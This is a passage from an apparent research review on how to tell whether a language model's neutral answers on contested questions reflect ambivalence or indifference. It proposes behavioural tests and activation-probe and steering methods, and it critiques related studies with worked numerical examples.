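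| A with the saving over A without it | 97% | 97% |
| A with the saving over B | 95% | 56% |
| B with the saving over A | 95% | 55% |

The second row confirms that the model counts the saving as an improvement. A simple score is the rise in A's share against B, divided by the rise when A is compared with itself. For the doors it is (95 − 50)/(97 − 50), or 0.96, and for the hospice it is 6/47, or 0.13. With 200 answers per comparison, chance could easily explain the hospice's 6-point rise, but not the 39-point gap between 95% and 56%.

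The saving has to be the right size. In Flanigan and Si's model, a respondent decides only if the total strength of the reasons, r, reaches a threshold t and the difference between the two sides, k, reaches u × r. Someone with no reasons on either side therefore needs a saving worth at least t, while someone torn between two equally strong sides stays torn if the saving is worth less than u × r. With t and u both at 0.25, as in their main simulation, no saving meets both conditions, because r can't exceed 1. If t is 0.05 and u stays at 0.25, a saving worth 0.10 works. Someone with no reasons then decides, but someone with reasons of 0.40 on each side now has 0.50 and 0.40, and the difference of 0.10 is well below the 0.225 required.

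Chang argues for parity by imagining a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. The researcher could find a suitable size for the saving in a similar way, by raising it in steps and recording when the model first chooses the hospice in 95% of samples. An indifferent model should reach that point at a smaller saving than a conflicted one. If even an enormous saving makes no difference, the model may be ignoring it or declining to advise.

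The test can also miss conflict. A model that reduces all its reasons to one net score, or that counts advantages, will respond to the saving equally in both cases, however strong the reasons were. When Hosseini and colleagues asked about incomplete preference lists, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes settled an unanswerable comparison with makeshift rules, such as counting how many stated comparisons each item had won. If a model chooses this way, one more advantage could tip its choice even when it has strong reasons on both sides.

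Mazeika and colleagues came close to this test when they offered GPT-4o money or a car, but their step from $3,000 to $10,000 was too large to count as a small improvement.

### Cancelling the considerations on one side

When the question is about a single thing, such as euthanasia, the researcher can remove most of the reasons against it in one conversation and most of the reasons for it in another. One prompt might ask the model to assume that no patient is ever under pressure and that doctors' prognoses are always right. The other might ask it to assume that palliative care relieves all suffering.

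Suppose each prompt removes 80% of the strength of one side, and the model then gives an overall rating equal to P − N.

| Stance (P, N) | Original rating | Objections cancelled | Benefits cancelled | Distance between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalence (9, 9) | 0 | +7.2 | −7.2 | 14.4 |
| Indifference (1, 1) | 0 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Univalent, favourable (9, 1) | +8 | +8.8 | +0.8 | 8.0 |

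If f is the share removed, the distance is

[P − (1 − f)N] − [(1 − f)P − N] = f(P + N).

Two ratings on an ordinary bipolar scale, taken under opposite assumptions, can therefore recover the intensity that a single rating loses. Forced yes-or-no answers would not recover it, because an indifferent model with no remaining objections to a stapler will answer yes every time, just like an ambivalent model whose objections to euthanasia have been removed.

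The calculation assumes that both prompts work equally well, which they may not. Facts about prognoses don't address the objection that killing is wrong, so a model whose unfavourable evaluation rests on that objection would barely change its stance. A prompt can also change the stance too much, because a request to ignore all objections may suggest that the user favours legalisation, and models often defer to a user's opinion.

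Each prompt therefore needs a control prompt of equal length, with an assumption that shouldn't affect the stance, such as that parliament votes in October and has 200 members. If irrelevant sentences move the rating by a point, a swing of 0.8 after relevant ones isn't evidence of ambivalence. The researcher should also run the test on dull subjects, such as wall paint. If the ratings move as much on these as on euthanasia, the model is following the prompt or repeating whichever side of the debate remains. Researchers can also weaken one side by altering the model's activations, but that method has its own difficulties.

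Research on people gives some reason to expect ambivalent stances to change. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, explain that a news report or a conversation with a friend can bring one side of a mixed attitude to mind, so a person's overall answer changes from one occasion to the next. However, only some earlier studies found that ambivalent attitudes were less stable.

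Luttrell and colleagues suspected that certainty made the difference. They analysed the answers of 418 Florida voters who said in early 1999, and again that June, whether they were pro-choice or pro-life. A quarter changed their answer, including 41 people who switched sides. Greater certainty went with less change among voters with one-sided views, but with more change among those with mixed views. Luttrell and colleagues suggest that certainty makes people trust whichever considerations come to mind. The voters came across those considerations in daily life, but for a model the prompt determines them, so the test doesn't have to wait for the model's answers to drift.

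The closest experiments on models changed the role or the framing but kept the facts the same. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models dilemmas that set one value against another, such as security against self-direction. Each model was asked for a decision with no assigned role, then for the view of someone on each side, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 6 for how closely it followed the value in question. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest when the role favoured the value, lowest when the role opposed it, and in between when there was no role. Scores for the two opposing roles differed by an average of 2.46 points.

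An indifferent model can play a security official too, so these swings are poor evidence of ambivalence. Changing the framing of a question is a little more informative. When Zhang and colleagues invited criticism of each value, all ten models evaluated stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition negatively. None negatively evaluated self-direction or universalism (concern for all people and for nature), which is the result a favourable univalent stance should produce. The negative evaluations are harder to interpret, because a model might criticise tradition because it already evaluated it strongly or simply because the prompt asked for criticism.

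### More information

A middling answer may also come from uncertainty, which political scientists have tried to separate from ambivalence by looking at how predictable people's answers are. An uncertain person knows too little about a policy to answer consistently, so more information should make their answers less variable. An ambivalent person has values that conflict over the policy, and more information gives them more reasons on each side, so their answers should stay just as variable or become more so.

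Most surveys ask each person a question once, which gives no direct view of variability. R. Michael Alvarez and John Brehm got round this in a 1995 study of attitudes to abortion with a *heteroskedastic probit model*, in which the probability of a yes is

p = Φ(m/σ).

Here m is the person's expected leaning, given their beliefs, and σ is the variability around it. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With m at 0.5, the probability of a yes is 69% if σ is 1 and 60% if σ is 2, so a larger σ brings the answers closer to an even split. In the model, σ can depend on characteristics such as how much a person knows or how strongly their values conflict, and those effects are estimated from the whole sample.

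On abortion, Alvarez and Brehm attributed the variability in people's answers to competing values. Somebody who believes both that women have a right to decide and that life begins at conception has reason to answer either way. *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* (Alvarez and Brehm, 1997) examined four policy choices and found that the variability there came from uncertainty, not ambivalence. Debates over racial policy are among the most bitter in America, so even an issue that sharply divides the public may not leave individuals torn. Likewise, a model's neutral answers on a famous controversy may not reflect ambivalence.

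The method depends on getting the rest of the equation right. If the equation omits a belief that matters to some people, their answers will look erratic and the error will be included in σ. R Documentation's *AbortionAmbivalence* lists a 2003 reanalysis of the abortion data by Altman and McDonald, on numerical accuracy, and a 2006 reanalysis by Keele and Park, on interpretation.

A language model makes part of this easier, because a researcher can ask it the same question hundreds of times and measure the variability directly. The researcher can also assign the information at random, whereas in surveys, well-informed people differ from others in education, age and much else.

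The subject would have to be absent from the models' training data, which already covers most of what anyone could tell them about abortion. The researcher could invent a town's parking scheme and describe it with two, four, eight or sixteen facts, half favourable and half unfavourable, in shuffled order. If the standard deviation of the model's ratings fell from 2.4 to 1.0 as facts were added, that would point to uncertainty. Ratings are better than yes-or-no answers here because yes-or-no answers that split 50/50 are already as variable as they can be, so their variability could not rise.

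If the variability stays constant, the model may be ambivalent, but an indifferent model that picks its ratings at random will be just as variable after sixteen facts as after two. Balanced information can help rule out uncertainty, but separating ambivalence from indifference still requires a change that affects only one side.

### Higher stakes

Raising the stakes strengthens the reasons on both sides by the same factor. In Flanigan and Si's model, the pair of kidney patients with small differences had sums of 0.05 and 0.04, which counted as indifference with both thresholds at 0.25. Differences eight times as large would give 0.40 and 0.32, which counts as conflict. If only one patient had an advantage, of 0.05, multiplying it by eight would produce a decision. A choice already in conflict stays in conflict, because the ratio of the two sums doesn't change. If the patients are identical,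 both sums are zero at any stakes, so the result is still indifference.

An ambivalent model should therefore stay undecided as the stakes rise, while an indifferent one should start to choose or become torn, unless it had no reasons at all. This difference can show only if the question includes a neutral option. Flanigan and Si cite work by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in which people facing difficult trade-offs put off the decision or chose nothing.

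Models' priorities change when a question becomes more concrete. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's answers to a standard questionnaire, which describes people who hold various values, with its answers to the dilemmas. In the dilemmas, benevolence and tradition gained priority in all ten models. Power and conformity lost priority in nine, and universalism in eight.

Zhang and colleagues then told the models that delay would cause systemic failure, demanded an immediate choice and forbade neutral answers. Under this pressure, all ten models gave security more priority and hedonism less. Because the prompt changed more than the stakes, the higher stakes may not have caused the shift. A test of stakes alone would change only the number of people affected, from ten to ten thousand.

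The scores are also relative, since Zhang and colleagues subtracted each model's average from its scores. If a model came to evaluate every value more strongly, its scores would not change. These results are good evidence that a questionnaire gives an incomplete picture of a model's priorities, but they can't show whether a middling score came from strong evaluations or weak ones.

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to studying ambivalence, but it tests how well models understand ambivalence in someone else. Its 345 high-stakes dilemmas come with descriptions of a character's values, and the model has to say whether that character would find an action acceptable. When the character endorses both sides equally, the correct answer is "Ambiguous". In another version, the character first favours one side and later endorses both equally, and the model answers for the earlier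 and the current view.

| Model (accuracy) | Both sides equal | Both acknowledged, one preferred | Changed character, earlier view | Changed character, current view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 95% | 98% | 60% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51% | 95% | 99% | 51% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12% | 97% | 94% | 37% |
| Mistral 123B | 63% | 85% | 97% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 86% | 91% | 25% |

Random guessing would score 33%, so three of these models did worse than chance on the evenly divided characters. Mistral 123B had the highest score of all 14 models tested. Two people who attempted a sample of dilemmas covering all the character types averaged 93%.

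Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in the last column to difficulty with changing values. Much of the drop may come from difficulty with answering "Ambiguous", which is the correct answer in that column too. Claude 4 Sonnet answered correctly about half the time, both when the character had changed and when the character hadn't. When a character's values were challenged but didn't change, so that the correct answer remained a clear yes or no, GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 4 points between the earlier and current views.

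These results don't measure the models' own stances. Lee and colleagues used the label "Ambiguous" because ambivalence is something a person experiences directly, while their questions concern a third party. The experiment also included no characters who care little about either side, so a model could score well without distinguishing ambivalence from indifference. Adding such characters, with a separate answer for them, would be a useful check before asking a model to report its own indifference.

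The results still matter for the tests proposed here, which all rely on the model registering a change to the question. If the model misses an instruction to assume that an objection no longer applies, its stance will stay the same, just as an indifferent model's would. Each test should therefore first require the model to restate what it has been asked to assume.

| Change to the question | Prediction for ambivalence or conflict | Prediction for indifference | Status with models |
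|---|---|---|---|
| Add a small benefit to one of two balanced options | Choices often stay split | Choices tip to the improved option | Proposal |
| Cancel the considerations on one side | Rating swings far to the other side | Rating barely moves | Proposal |
| Assign a role or a positive or negative framing | Answers follow the prompt | Answers may follow it too | Tried by Zhang and colleagues |
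| Add irrelevant text of equal length | Little change | Little change | Proposed control |
| Add balanced information | Variability stays or rises | Variability stays the same; it falls under uncertainty | Proposal, based on surveys of people |
| Raise the stakes alone | Model stays undecided | Model starts to choose or becomes torn, if it had any reasons | Proposal |
| Combine higher stakes with urgency and a ban on neutral answers | Model has to choose | Model has to choose | Tried by Zhang and colleagues |
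| Change a character's values | None for the model's own stance | None for the model's own stance | Tried by Lee and colleagues |

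## Reading opposed evaluations from a model's activations

The tests so far all use a model's answers, which combine its evaluations into a single output. If the model computes favourable and unfavourable evaluations separately before answering, researchers may be able to read both from its activations. To do this, they need the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download the weights of open models such as Llama or Gemma, but this kind of work on GPT or Claude is normally possible only inside the companies that built them.

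### Difference probes and separate probes

One layer's activations, perhaps several thousand numbers, are a point in a space with that many dimensions. A linear probe picks out one direction in the space and measures how far along it the point lies. Suppose one direction represents favourable evaluation and another, at right angles to it, represents unfavourable evaluation. A model's activations might measure 0.9 along both directions for euthanasia and 0.1 along both for staplers.

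A probe that measures "favourable minus unfavourable" gives zero for both euthanasia and staplers. Two separate probes, one for favourable and one for unfavourable evaluation, give totals of 1.8 for euthanasia and 0.2 for staplers. Reading a model's activations with a bipolar probe is therefore no better than using a bipolar scale.

Researchers can build a difference probe without meaning to. A simple way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations for one group of texts from the average for another. If favourable texts average (0.9, 0.1) and unfavourable texts average (0.1, 0.9), the result is (0.8, −0.8), the difference direction. Neutral texts make it possible to find a separate direction for each side. If they average (0.1, 0.1), subtracting that from each group's average gives (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8).

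*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to recognise the better of two answers from the activations for the chosen answer minus those for the rejected one. The training data include each difference with both signs, so that the probe can't rely on the overall size of the activations. This method suits a probe for preferences, but it deliberately removes information about intensity.

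In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between pairs of tasks, fitted one utility score per task to the choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. This probe is bipolar too, because each utility score already combines the positive and negative evaluations of a task into one number.

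### Choosing the neutral examples

Separate probes can still mislead if the neutral texts differ from the others in more than evaluation. Suppose that both favourable and unfavourable texts use more heated language than neutral ones, and that heat has its own direction in the model's activations. The two probes might then be (0.8, 0, 1) and (0, 0.8, 1), where the third number is the component along the heat direction. Any heated text would raise both readings, so a one-sided rant would look ambivalent.

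Researchers measure such overlap by the *cosine* between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if opposite. In this example it is 0.61. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found a similar overlap among probes for six unrelated properties of text, such as tense and topic. The average cosine was 0.013 when each property had its own matched neutral sentences, but 0.53 when all six shared one pool of 40 neutral statements. A researcher should therefore write separate neutral sentences for the favourable and unfavourable probes.

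However, matching neutral sentences for length and topic doesn't control for emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes for six moral themes, including care, fairness and loyalty, and these had an average cosine of 0.26 even with matched neutral sentences. The probes may share something specifically moral, or they may overlap because moral statements tend to be emotional. The experiment didn't test which explanation is right. For probes of stance, the neutral set should include some heated texts that take no side on the subject.

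Mislabeled training examples can also mislead a probe. Öhman and Mohammad (2026), in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, studied what happens when a program reduces the emotions in a tweet to either positive or negative. Tweets with emotions of both kinds made up 9.0% of the test set but caused 54.8% of the errors. They were also more than twice as likely as other tweets to carry a label that lumps neutral and mixed texts together. A probe that learns "neutral" from such a category will treat some ambivalent texts as examples of no evaluation. Öhman and Mohammad suggest keeping a separate class for mixed texts. This class would also make a good test for a pair of probes, one for positive and one for negative evaluation, trained only on one-sided and neutral texts. Both should give high readings on mixed texts.

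Even with good training data, probes can't separate two evaluations that the model doesn't represent separately. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, report that many kinds of judgement run along one dominant axis, which combines how good something is with whether the model accepts a claim as true. If the model had only that axis, probes for the two opposed evaluations would have a cosine near −1. But a dominant axis can coexist with smaller ones, and it might represent a net result that the model computes from two earlier evaluations.

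Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Negative Before Positive* that models process good and bad news separately. Venkatesh gave three small models good, bad and neutral versions of the same event, such as getting into a PhD programme, being turned down, or just receiving an email about it. Good and bad news had their strongest effects at different depths in the network. The measure of those effects is weak, though, because it compared the probability of words such as "wonderful" with that of supposedly negative words that included "okay", "noted" and "fine", and so partly confused a bland reply with a negative one.

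### True, false and neither

Factual statements provide better evidence that separate probes can find a kind of middle that a two-way probe misses. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) used 16 open models and three kinds of statement: true ones, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France", false ones, and ones about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model should have little support for either a statement about invented things or its denial, which is the factual counterpart of indifference.

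Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the invented ones as true or false with high confidence, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had added a procedure that let the probes abstain. They also trained three probes, each to separate one kind of statement from the other two. Together these three did much better, and the version that used every word of a statement also worked best on subjects absent from its training data. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, which is a reason to doubt that a single line from false to true is enough.

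Some of this separation may come from unfamiliar names. The probes for true and false statements must both reject invented names, so each can learn to respond partly to familiarity. That would make their directions less opposite even if truth and falsehood lay on one line. The "neither" probe may likewise respond to unfamiliarity, so a researcher can't simply reuse it to detect indifference to familiar things such as staplers.

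No class covered statements with strong support on both sides, and a final step turned the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. That makes sense for facts, but it would be a mistake for two probes of stance. Scores of (3, 3) and (−3, −3) would both become 50% favourable and 50% unfavourable, which would again lose the intensity. The researcher should report the two scores without converting them to probabilities.

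### A score for internal conflict

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) came closer to measuring ambivalence by looking inside a model for disagreement between two ethical theories. Whether an act is right depends on rules and duties in *deontology* and on consequences in *utilitarianism*. Breaking a promise in order to help a stranger might be wrong under deontology but right under utilitarianism.

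They trained one probe on the deontology questions in ETHICS, a standard collection of moral scenarios, and another on its utilitarian questions. Each probe produces a probability between 0 and 1, p_d for deontology and p_u for utilitarianism. Its confidence is c = 2|p − 0.5|, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 0 or 1. The conflict score is the disagreement between the probes multiplied by the lower of the two confidences:

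C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u).

| p_d | p_u | Disagreement | Lower confidence | C | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | Confident and opposed |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | Confident and agreed |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | Only one confident |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither confident |

A high score indicates a pattern that resembles ambivalence, but a score of zero doesn't establish indifference. A scenario that is clearly acceptable under both theories scores the same as one on which neither probe gives a clear result. Publishing both probabilities would distinguish these cases, as it does for split ratings. Each probability is also a bipolar scale, so a p_d of 0.5 could come from two conflicting duties.

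Xu and colleagues then tested whether the model's answers were less consistent when its internal conflict was higher. They took scenarios with conflict scores in the top and bottom quarters, sampled ten answers to each, and calculated the entropy of the choices.

| Model | Scenarios analysed | Correlation of conflict with entropy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
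| Qwen 2.5 7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

All three correlations are positive, but conflict accounts for only 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy. These figures are probably too high for scenarios in general, because leaving out the middle half of the scores tends to strengthen a correlation. High entropy also doesn't rule out indifference.

### What the later checks found

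After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks, and the results weaken the case considerably. In one check, they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning. The probes' outputs before and after rewording correlated only weakly, so the probes partly respond to the phrasing typical of each set of questions in ETHICS. The conflict score magnifies these changes in output. If rewording moves p_d from 0.95 to 0.60 while p_u stays at 0.05, C falls from 0.81 to 0.11.

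Another check used *steering*, adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering along the probes' directions changed how often the models chose answer A over answer B, but it didn't make their moral judgements more accurate. Accuracy is perhaps an unfair test, because pushing every verdict towards "acceptable" would correct some answers and make others wrong. The shift between the letters is more worrying because it suggests that the probes had partly learned the format of the answers. Opposite readings from two probes could then reflect a difference in letters rather than in ethics.

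Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't control for how difficult the scenarios were. A convoluted scenario might make the probes less accurate and the model's answers erratic. If difficulty had a correlation of 0.6 with both conflict and entropy, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.36 between the two, about what they found for Mistral. They recommend repeating the analysis with difficulty held constant, using measures of difficulty such as the gap between the probabilities of the two answers.

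The two probes were also trained on different kinds of questions. The deontology prompts gave a scenario with an excuse and asked whether the scenario should occur, while the utilitarian prompts gave two scenarios and asked which was preferable. Any prompt that resembles one set will therefore be unlike the training data of the other probe. When Xu and colleagues tested probes on parts of ETHICS that the probes hadn't been trained on, the predictions remained high-confidence even where accuracy was close to chance. A high-confidence disagreement between the two probes may therefore reflect an error in one of them.

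The low end of the scale matters most for finding indifference, but it is also the least reliable. Nearly half the scenarios had a conflict score of zero in Llama 3.3 70B. When Xu and colleagues retrained the probes on different samples of the data, the overall ranking of scenarios by conflict was fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.76. But the bottom quarter contained largely different scenarios each time. Of the scenarios that fell in the bottom quarter after either of two retrainings, only about 29% did so after both.

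### Probes for particular values

Researchers can look for single values instead of whole ethical theories. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each of ten values, including patriotism, equality and curiosity, in six open models. GPT-4o scored each word of the training texts from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. Half the texts had nothing to do with the value, which gave each probe a true zero. The probes were trained on abstract descriptions but also detected the values in stories about particular events.

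This design measures the strength of each value separately, so the readings for equality and individualism can both be high or both be low. But the probes measure whether a value is present, not whether the model evaluates something favourably. An attack on patriotism should raise the patriotism reading as much as a defence of it does. To measure P and N, a researcher could use the same method but have GPT-4o score each passage separately for how strongly it supports a policy and how strongly it opposes it.

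Others have looked for a direction that represents a moral dilemma as a whole. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for moral themes and changed models' moral behaviour by intervening on them. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 300 invented dilemmas between two such themes, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. Both themes contributed about equally to each dilemma's direction, but together they accounted for only 12% of it, compared with 4% for a pair of unrelated themes.

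The evidence doesn't establish Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that the model represents moral tension itself and not a judgement it has already settled. The probes learned only to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so the remaining 88% could reflect anything the dilemmas have in common, including a dramatic style. The experiment also didn't compare these directions with the models' choices.

### Potentials that record only a margin

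In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) tried to predict which value prevails when a request brings two into conflict. For example, a request for help knocking down a wasp nest without a professional sets helpfulness against avoiding harm. After a model answered such a request, another model scored the answer from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value. Each value was scored separately, so both scores could be high or both low.

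Che and Wu then trained their probes only on y, the difference between the scores, so answers scored (90, 90) and (10, 10) both have y = 0. They call y between −15 and 15 an "indifference band" and leave it out when they evaluate predictions. In conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy, more than half of the Qwen models' answers fell in this band. The name is misleading because the band includes answers that served both values well, such as those scored (90, 90).

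The *potentials* in the method's name look like separate strengths for each value. In the simplest version, one number z summarises the activations, each value i has a fixed loading λᵢ, and its potential is λᵢz. The predicted margin between values i and j is

λᵢz − λⱼz = (λᵢ − λⱼ)z.

Suppose z is 1 and the loadings are 0.3 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.5. Adding 10 to both loadings gives potentials of 10.3 and 9.8, and the margin is still 0.5. Only differences between loadings affect the fit, and Che and Wu set their overall level by convention, making all the loadings add up to zero. The sum of two potentials therefore doesn't measure intensity. The two potentials also depend on the same z, so they can't vary independently.

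The method does predict margins well. Before the model had written anything, a version fitted to each pair of values could often predict which answers would go against the priority in the model's instructions. It scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that used only the text scored about 0.70 at best. With little extra work, a researcher could keep both strengths by training one probe per value on the original scores from 0 to 100, though the probes would still measure how well an answer served each value, not how strongly the model evaluated it.

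| Measure | What the probes learn to predict | Does it keep strength on both sides? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | One utility per task | No, only the net value |
| True, false and neither | Three kinds of factual statement | Separates weak support on both sides, but has no class for strong support on both |
| Conflict score | Verdicts of two ethical theories | The two probabilities keep part of it, but the combined score loses it at zero |
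| Value probes | How strongly a text brings a value to mind | Yes, but for the presence of a value and not its evaluation |
| Constitutional Value Potentials | Difference between two scores | No, only the margin |

### Suppressing one side

High readings from both the P and N probes may reflect the prompt rather than the model's stance, just as high split ratings may reflect the public debate. Gilg and colleagues show one way to check. They gave Gemma harmful and harmless versions of the same tasks, and their probe scored the harmless ones higher by 4.52 points. When the prompt assigned the model an evil character, the probe scored the harmful ones higher by 1.15 points. A similar probe on a separate program that only encodes text scored the harmless versions higher with and without the evil character, so the reversal probably reflects a change in the model's evaluation and not just in the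 words. Probes for P and N should pass the same kind of comparison.

A stronger test would alter the activations directly. It is the internal counterpart of cancelling the considerations on one side in a prompt: the researcher suppresses one evaluation and sees whether the stance tips to the other side. Let u be the unfavourable direction, with length 1, and let m be the average reading along it for neutral texts. The researcher replaces the activations x with

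x − (u·x − m)u,

which sets the unfavourable reading to m and changes nothing at right angles to u. The researcher then repeats the procedure for the favourable direction. With m at 0.1 and an overall rating equal to P − N, the predictions are:

| Stance (P, N) | Unaltered rating | Unfavourable side suppressed | Favourable side suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalence (0.9, 0.9) | 0 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
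| Indifference (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Univalent, unfavourable (0.1, 0.9) | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

These predictions assume that the two directions are at right angles. If their cosine is c, suppressing the unfavourable side also removes a share c² of the favourable evaluation. Using a shared pool of neutral texts gave a cosine of 0.53, which would mean a loss of 28%. If the directions were exact opposites, all of the favourable evaluation would be lost, and the stance couldn't tip.

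Gilg and colleagues have tried parts of this test. They added their preference vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for another, which raised how often Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99%. When they altered only one of two harmless tasks, subtracting the vector could make the model choose the other task every time, but adding it helped only a little. They suggest this is because the model already valued most of these tasks highly. But since the vector represents net value, subtracting it could reduce attraction or increase aversion. The same steering had no comparable effect on Qwen-3.5-122B, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences even better than Gemma's.

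Other interventions also acted on the margin or on a whole axis. Che and Wu moved the balance between two values by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, while random directions moved it by 3.2. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) describes removing the whole negative-to-positive axis, and so both sides at once, to test how well a model could still classify a text's sentiment. Venkatesh instead steered with separate good-news and bad-news directions. The good-news direction made the replies to at least 92% of neutral prompts more positive, but the bad-news direction was unreliable and in one model had the opposite of the expected effect.

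Zhang, Kang and colleagues amplified and suppressed single values, which shifted decisions mainly where the model had no strong initial leaning. Amplifying a value can't by itself separate ambivalence from indifference, because it gives an indifferent model a new reason. Suppression is more informative because an indifferent model has little to suppress. None of these experiments ran the proposed test, which is to suppress only the unfavourable evaluation of something the model rated as neutral and compare the result with a subject on which the model is known to be indifferent.

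Suppressing an evaluation may leave a model's rating unchanged even if the model is ambivalent. Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that all predicted preferences, so a model may still have other copies of an evaluation after researchers remove one. Researchers should therefore first test the method on a subject on which the model's stance is clearly unfavourable. If suppressing the unfavourable side doesn't bring the model's rating of that subject close to neutral, the method has missed part of the evaluation, and an unchanged rating on euthanasia is no evidence that the model is indifferent.

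## Tracking how an answer forms across layers and in written reasoning

Researchers can also track how an answer forms without altering the model's activations. Psychologists have done something similar by recording the path of a computer mouse as a person moves it toward an answer.

### Mouse paths and response times

In *The path of ambivalence*, Schneider, van Harreveld and colleagues (2015) showed students a word such as "euthanasia" and had them move the mouse from the bottom of the screen to "positive" in one top corner or "negative" in the other. They recorded the mouse's position about 70 times a second and drew a straight line from the start of each path to its end. They measured *pull* as the furthest the path strayed from that line towards the rejected answer. Someone with only positive feelings about sunshine should go almost straight to "positive", while someone who chooses "positive"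 for euthanasia may first drift towards "negative".

Study 1 compared ambivalent topics, such as abortion and alcohol, with univalent ones, such as holidays and abuse. Ambivalent topics like euthanasia may be harder to bring to mind than univalent ones like sunshine, so Study 2 used pictures of familiar foods, with chocolate and fries as ambivalent foods and apples and bread as univalent ones. Study 3 combined the two sets.

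| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 49 | 38 | 45 |
| Pull, ambivalent and univalent | 0.55 and 0.33 | 0.44 and 0.25 | 0.48 and 0.19 |
| Response time in milliseconds, ambivalent and univalent | 1,475 and 1,271 | 1,518 and 1,251 | 1,563 and 1,241 |
| Correlation of pull with response time | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.28 |
| Correlation of pull with felt ambivalence | none detected | 0.40 | 0.34 |
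| Correlation of pull with potential ambivalence | none detected | 0.38 | none detected |

Ambivalent topics produced more pull and slower answers every time, yet students who showed more pull were not reliably slower. Answers to ambivalent topics also remained slower after adjusting for pull, so something else must slow people down. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people may consider more aspects of the topic, or hold back once they notice a conflict. The samples are too small to settle how pull relates to self-reports, since a study of 49 people would miss a true correlation of 0.3 nearly half the time.

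None of the three studies separates ambivalence from indifference, because each compared ambivalent topics only with univalent ones. Neutral items appeared only in practice trials, and in Study 2 these were pictures of baskets and a grey desk cabinet. A person with no opinion of a desk cabinet may also hesitate between "positive" and "negative", so pull might measure only the difficulty of choosing.

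Schneider and Mattes (2021), in *Mix is different from nix*, tested this possibility by having 250 people evaluate neutral, ambivalent and univalent items. The paths for ambivalent items differed distinctly from those for neutral items. So in people, the path to a forced answer can contain information about ambivalence that the answer doesn't.

### Reading the favoured answer at each layer

Response time has no useful counterpart in a model that answers with a single token, because every question passes through the same number of layers. But the layers run in order, and one answer may score highest in the middle layers and another in the last.

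Researchers can track how an answer forms across layers with the *logit lens*. A model normally turns activations into token probabilities only after its last layer. The lens applies this final step to an earlier layer's activations, which gives the probabilities the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used the lens on questions with a tempting wrong answer. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, for example, but Chicago is much better known. At each layer ℓ they computed the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one:

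D(ℓ) = log p(correct) − log p(wrong).

Let m be the lowest value of D at any layer, and let L be the last layer. Their first measure, *change of mind*, is 0 if m is never negative. Otherwise it is

min(0, D(L)) − m.

Their second measure, *time to decision*, is the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead until the end. The printed formula takes the latest such layer, but that would always be the last layer when the model answers correctly, so they must mean the earliest. If D is 0.5, −3, −1, 1 and 2 over five layers, m is −3, the change of mind is 3 and the time to decision is layer 4.

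Hu and colleagues tested 18 base language models, which have had no post-training, from six families and with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. The questions covered capitals, animals (a whale is a mammal but resembles a fish), the gender of people in various professions, and logical arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. Decisions generally came later when a question had a tempting wrong answer. Change of mind was generally larger too, except on the questions about gender and logic.

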